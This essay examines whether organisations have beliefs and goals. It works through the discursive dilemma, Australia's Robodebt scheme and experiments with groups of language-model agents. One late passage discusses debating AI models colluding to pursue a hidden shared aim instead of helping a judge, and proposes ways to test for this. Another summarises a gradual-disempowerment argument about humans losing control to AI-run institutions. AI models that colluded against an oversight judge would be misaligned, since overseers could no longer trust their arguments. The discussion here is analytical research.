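People use the intentional stance on organisations almost as readily as on each other. When one airline cuts its fares, an analyst may predict that a rival will follow, because it wants to keep its passengers and knows they compare prices. She can predict this without knowing who sets the rival's fares.

Deborah Tollefsen applies Dennett's account to organisations in *Organizations as true believers* (2002). On this account, a system has beliefs if the intentional stance reliably predicts its behaviour, so if the stance reliably predicts what some organisations do, those organisations have beliefs. In *Collective intentionality and the social sciences* (2002), she argues that some groups are literally agents, and that social scientists have good reason to accept explanations that attribute beliefs and goals to the group itself.

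Christian List and Philip Pettit set out a theory of how such groups work in their book *Group Agency* (2011). Ten years later, List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gave a short argument that they are real:

1. We can't make sense of what certain organised groups do without treating them as agents.
2. If we need to credit something with a property to explain its behaviour, we have a provisional reason to think that it has that property.

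Economists model firms as rational agents, and scholars of international relations do the same with states. List suggests that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economists' picture of a self-interested agent better than any human does. Not every collection of people can usefully be treated as an agent. Treating the pedestrians on a street as one agent explains nothing, and List thinks the agents in a strike are still the individual workers. But an organisation can count as an agent even if its members disagree bitterly about what it should do.

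List requires more of an agent than Dennett does. It must have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on both. A company's sales forecasts and approved budgets are plausible candidates for such states. On this view, successful prediction is good evidence that a group has these states, but being predictable in this way is not the same as having them. List also describes group agents as a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics.

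### A verdict that most of the panel rejects

A group's view can differ from the view of most of its members. Suppose a three-person panel must decide whether a woman on benefits owes a penalty. She owes one if and only if the agency overpaid her and she failed to report income.

| Member | Did the agency overpay her? | Did she fail to report income? | Does she owe the penalty? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
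| Adams | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Baker | Yes | No | No |
| Clark | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the panel adopted the majority view on every question, it would hold that she meets both conditions for the penalty but doesn't owe it, even though each member's own views are consistent. Philosophers call this inconsistency the discursive dilemma.

A panel that has to give consistent reasons must overrule a majority on some question. If it votes on the two conditions and draws the conclusion from them, it holds that she owes the penalty, although two of the three members think she doesn't. If it votes only on the penalty, it has to reject a condition that two members accept.

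With a third condition, the panel can even reach a verdict that none of its members agrees with. Suppose she must also have received a warning, and each member thinks a different one of the three conditions is unmet. Each condition then passes by two votes to one, so the panel imposes the penalty, though all three members think she doesn't owe it.

List draws on general proofs that a group's view on a question can depend on more than what its members think about that question. If Baker came to agree with Clark that the agency hadn't overpaid the woman, the members' votes on the penalty would stay the same, but a panel that votes on the conditions would now reject the penalty. An observer who polled the members only about the penalty couldn't tell the two cases apart, but one who knew which conditions the panel had accepted could predict its verdict.

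### Whether only the members have beliefs

A sceptic can accept all this and still say that only Adams, Baker and Clark have beliefs. On this view, "the panel believes she owes the penalty" is shorthand for the result of the panel's voting procedure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* describes a similar view, that it is useful but strictly false to say the Federal Reserve believes interest rates should stay low. One reply is that holding organisations responsible, as in lawsuits against tobacco companies, seems to presuppose that they have beliefs and intentions. But that practice might also rest on a useful fiction, and List warns that our need for someone to hold responsible doesn't show that a group is fit for the role.

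A better reply appeals to how much an observer must know to make a prediction. The sceptic can predict the panel's decision from six votes and a rule. To predict an airline with 20,000 employees the same way, an observer would have to know what hundreds of managers believe, what their bosses reward them for and how their decisions combine. The analyst needs only the competitor's fares and one goal. Her prediction also holds when staff change, because whoever replaces the head of pricing will probably match the competitor's fares too. Once she knows the airline's goal, she can ignore the details of who works there, much as someone who knows the temperature of the water in a kettle can ignore the motion of its molecules.

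This reply works better for some organisations than for others. If one owner makes every decision in a firm, the owner's goals predict its behaviour just as easily, so a separate goal for the firm would be redundant. If an organisation is badly divided, there may be no single set of goals that predicts much of its behaviour. *Deficiencies of practical rationality in organizations* (2019) contrasts the unity of a person's actions with the disunity of an organisation's. A sales department may promise customers a product that the engineers have already cancelled, and an observer who assumed the company was rational would predict neither decision.

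### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Automation can make an organisation's goals a worse guide to its decisions, because a program applies its rule to every case, whether or not the result serves the rule's purpose. An Australian scheme known as Robodebt is a well-documented example. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), its purpose was to identify and recover overpayments to people suspected of under-reporting their earnings while on benefits. The Department of Human Services designed it to work in five steps:

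1. Take the yearly earnings that a person's employers had reported to the tax office.
2. Spread them evenly over the fortnights in the period, which was often the whole year.
3. Compare the result with what the person had declared for each fortnight.
4. Ask the person to explain any difference.
5. If the person didn't explain it, treat the averaged figure as real income and demand repayment.

The law, however, based benefits on what people actually earned in each fortnight. Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half. She claims benefits only while she is out of work, and correctly declares no income. Her employer reports $26,000, which the program spreads over 26 fortnights at $1,000 each. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100 a fortnight (a simplified rule), the program calculates an overpayment of $450 for each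 of the 13 fortnights she was out of work, and she gets a demand for $5,850 even though she owes nothing.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, later established how this had happened. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces its overview. The department planned to review 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. The government expected the package containing the scheme to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through the scheme itself. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to calculate debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

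The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019. It later agreed to refund $746 million to about 381,000 people and to write off $1.751 billion in debts. In *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*, the minister quotes the commission's estimate that the scheme cost the government about $971 million in total.

### Three ways to predict the scheme

We can try to predict what the department would do from its official aim of recovering real overpayments, from the averaging rule, or from the large number of reviews and the promised savings that its staff had to deliver.

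| Situation | Official aim | Averaging rule | Staff incentives | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A recipient with irregular earnings doesn't reply | Ask the employer for details | Demand the averaged amount | Do whatever costs least | The program demanded the averaged amount |
| Tests show that averaged debts are usually wrong | Stop averaging | No prediction | Carry on | Officials carried on |
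| A tribunal finds that averaging can't prove a debt | Stop averaging, or appeal | No prediction | Correct that case and carry on | Officials corrected that case and carried on |

The rule is by far the best guide to individual demands. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) describes a 2014 analysis, done before the scheme began, in which just over 95% of the debts calculated by averaging differed from the manually calculated amounts. An observer who expected each demand to match the manual calculation would have been wrong about almost all of them, though the figure doesn't show by how much. Someone who knew the rule and the person's records could usually have calculated the demand exactly. This design-stance prediction failed where the program had faults, such as when it counted earnings twice because it hadn't matched an employer's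 name correctly.

The officials' incentives are a better guide than the rule to what they would do once they learned that the rule was inaccurate. The Attorney-General's Department summary says that the branch that devised the scheme was under growing pressure to carry out more reviews, and that a focus on savings and numbers meant stopping "was never an option". *Top staff resistant to robodebt overhaul* (The New Daily, 2022) reports a former manager's testimony that senior staff resisted an overhaul because budget targets required more interventions. The Australian broadcaster SBS reports a later finding that people in the department often saw criticism as delaying government policy.

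The incentives also explain how officials treated people who didn't reply. In a 2015 pilot, about 60% of recipients didn't respond, far more than the budget allowed for. Silence led to averaging, which should have alarmed anyone trying to recover only real overpayments, but it also produced debts at little cost, which suited anyone trying to meet a savings target. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that recipients would have to respond online.

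The department also ran a manual version of the scheme in 2015 that relied on averaging, so automation was not the source of the error. Staff who have to follow a rule can be predicted from it as well as a computer can. But under the older system, compliance officers examined each file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year, whereas by late 2016 the automated scheme was sending 20,000 letters a week.

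### The declared aim and the aim that predicts

An organisation's declared aim, as given by its leaders, founding laws or official documents, may differ from the aim that best predicts its decisions. For Robodebt, the aim "deliver the promised savings" predicts many decisions that "recover real overpayments" doesn't. It also meets Bennett's unity condition, because it connects episodes with little else in common. Officials omitted averaging from the proposal that went to Cabinet, designed letters to discourage telephone calls, and did not act on draft legal advice in 2018 that averaging was unlawful.

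By 2017, officials may mainly have wanted to avoid admitting a mistake. That aim also fits much of the same record, as often happens with individual agents. When a recipient challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero, hoping to end the case. This might have spared it an embarrassing judgment, but it would also have protected the money raised by every other averaged debt. By then it was apparent that the scheme would never save as much as the government had promised, yet officials still defended it. A wish to avoid embarrassment explains that slightly better, although they may still have wanted the smaller savings.

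The goals of particular people are another rival explanation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated six people and found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled another department while officials were preparing the 2015 proposal, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four. If the choices of a few people explain most of what happened, we don't need to attribute a separate goal to the department.

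But the scheme outlasted several ministers and a change of department head. The new head had played no part in developing it, yet told the Ombudsman in 2019 that its legal position was "not uncertain". This continuity is some evidence that the department itself had a goal. It isn't conclusive, because the department's chief lawyer had assured her that the scheme was lawful, so her own beliefs might explain what she did.

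To credit an organisation with an aim that it doesn't declare, we should look for several kinds of evidence:

- The aim predicts decisions that we didn't use to infer it, and does so better than the declared aim, even after we count the bits needed to state it and its exceptions.
- It predicts choices that the organisation's written rules leave open.
- It still works after the staff change, and the goals of a few individuals don't predict the same decisions as cheaply.
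- The organisation changes its methods when another method would serve the aim better.
- Information about the aim, such as progress towards a target, reaches the people who make decisions and affects what they do.

For Robodebt, there is strong evidence that savings targets reached decision-makers and influenced them, but weaker evidence about changes of method. The department head recalled the minister saying, when the government had to give up averaging in 2019, that they would "double down" and find other data to identify debts. The commission thought the minister probably did say "double down", and that he meant the government would recover debts by other means. One could predict this from a savings target, but also from the official aim of recovering real overpayments. Removing the savings target while averaging was still in use would have been a better test, but nobody did that.

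A harmful result isn't enough to show that an organisation has a harmful aim. List discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the company had terrible safety procedures. Knowing this would have helped an observer predict further accidents, but only as a fact about how the company worked, not about what it aimed for, since an accident did nothing to further its goals.

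Outsiders often lack the information to make these comparisons. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that agencies publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, and document the assumptions behind their savings estimates. People could use the published rules to predict decisions in individual cases. If auditors could see the savings assumptions, they could better understand what officials had to deliver.

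### Groups of language-model agents

Researchers can study groups of language models much more closely than government departments, because they write the members' instructions and can record every action. Riedl (2025) tested whether such groups are more than collections of individuals in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*. In the main experiments, ten agents each choose a whole number and try to make the total equal a hidden target. They can't communicate, see one another's guesses or find out the group's size. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

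The game is hard if everyone reacts in the same way. If the total is 20 too low and all ten agents add 5, it becomes 30 too high. If they then all subtract 5, it is 20 too low again. They do better if some agents make large changes while others make none.

Riedl ran 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents, 200 with each of three prompts. The first prompt contained only the rules. The second added a persona for each agent, with an occupation, a personality and values. The third included personas and also an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

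The experiment measured synergy, which is information that several sources give together but not separately. Suppose a lamp lights only when two tossed coins land differently. Seeing one coin tells us nothing about the lamp, but seeing both tells us whether it is lit, so the synergy is one bit. Riedl's test for the whole group is

S = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(Xₖ now; V next)

Here V is the group's error, Xₖ is agent k's guess (measured from an equal share of the target), and I is the number of bits that one quantity gives about another. The score is positive if the group's present error gives more bits about its next error than the agents' guesses do when each is counted separately and the bits are added up. The test can miss synergy when agents duplicate one another. If the group's error and all ten guesses gave the same single bit about its next error, the score would be 1 − 10 = −9.

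After a correction for bias, scores were above zero overall with all three prompts. But only about 3.5% of the groups individually passed a threshold that about 5% would pass by chance. The combined statistical evidence was very strong, but it doesn't show which groups had synergy.

The prompts affected how the agents coordinated. Three agents' guesses, taken together, reliably gave information about the group's next error only in groups whose agents were told to think about the others. Even in those groups, the third agent added almost no information to that from the most informative pair. Riedl concludes that the agents were aligning with the shared feedback instead of forming more complicated combinations.

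Success rates didn't differ significantly between the three prompts. Neither synergy nor redundancy (the information that agents duplicate) predicted success on its own. Groups with more of both did better, and each increased the benefit of the other by 27% on the log-odds scale. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) interprets redundancy here as agreement on the goal and synergy as a division of roles. Riedl found similar signs of synergy with three other capable models, but the small Llama 8B mostly kept overshooting, and agents running on Qwen3 could get stuck reasoning endlessly about what to do.

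A positive score shows that one number for the whole group can predict more than ten separate readings of its members can, which supports describing the group as a unit because that description is simpler. It doesn't mean that the group's error contains information missing from its members' guesses, since anyone who knew all ten guesses and the target could calculate the error. The score also doesn't show that the group is an agent. Very simple systems also have synergy, as Riedl points out, and the goal of reaching the target came from the prompt.

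Riedl also didn't test whether a group does better than one agent. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) compares groups with individuals working separately and accounts for the computation used. The strongest baseline counts the individuals as successful if any one of them finds the answer. This is demanding, because if ten agents each had an independent 30% chance, at least one would succeed 97% of the time. Groups given a prompt on how to organise themselves reached the third level of the study's scale with less than half the token budget, although this was only a descriptive comparison. According to the study, groups of models, like groups of people, also tend to discuss what everyone knows and overlook facts that only one member knows.

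A group that works well together may still have no goal beyond the one its designers set. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) offers a framework for determining when several models act as one agent, and applies it to debates in which two models argue against each other to help a judge find the truth. If the debaters collude, they may in effect become one agent with a different aim. We could test for this by changing what collusion would achieve, as Kenton and colleagues changed the ice under the mouse. If both debaters then changed their arguments in ways that served the shared aim, we would have evidence that they were pursuing it together.

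*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines how competent agents can each serve their own user well and together produce a result that is bad for everyone. An observer who inferred the group's goal from that result would be wrong.

*Conversable Complexity* (2026) suggests questioning the agents and reading their messages, since they communicate in ordinary language. The messages are probably better evidence than the answers, because individual models often give reasons that don't match what drove their choices.

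### When institutions need people less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose control of their societies without any hostile AI or sudden advance in AI's abilities. Institutions serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI systems do more of this work, institutions will need people less, and competition will push institutions to replace people wherever AI is cheaper. People will then have less income and bargaining power to influence companies and governments. For example, a government that got most of its revenue from taxing AI companies would have less reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated.

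This argument holds even if institutions have no goals of their own, as long as managers respond to costs and organisations with lower costs displace the others. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) accordingly classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and not caused by any single agent.

The argument needs dependence on human labour to be an important reason why institutions serve people, and Robodebt supports this only partially. Recipients lost a safeguard when the department stopped using compliance officers to check each case. But the department abandoned averaging because two recipients went to court and the government's own lawyers advised that averaging couldn't prove a debt, not because it needed the recipients' labour. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that courts and elections also depend on people having influence, and that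 even these took four years to stop the scheme. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises their scenario, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

Whether an institution has goals matters when choosing a remedy. If an agency harms people only because of a badly designed rule, correcting the rule should be enough. If it also has a stable goal of reaching a savings target, we should expect officials to find other ways to reach it, and requiring human involvement might achieve little. In 2017, the Australian department added a manual step before its system could calculate a debt by averaging, but kept its commitment to the savings. Over the next three financial years, it still used averaging for between 52% and 66% of debts.
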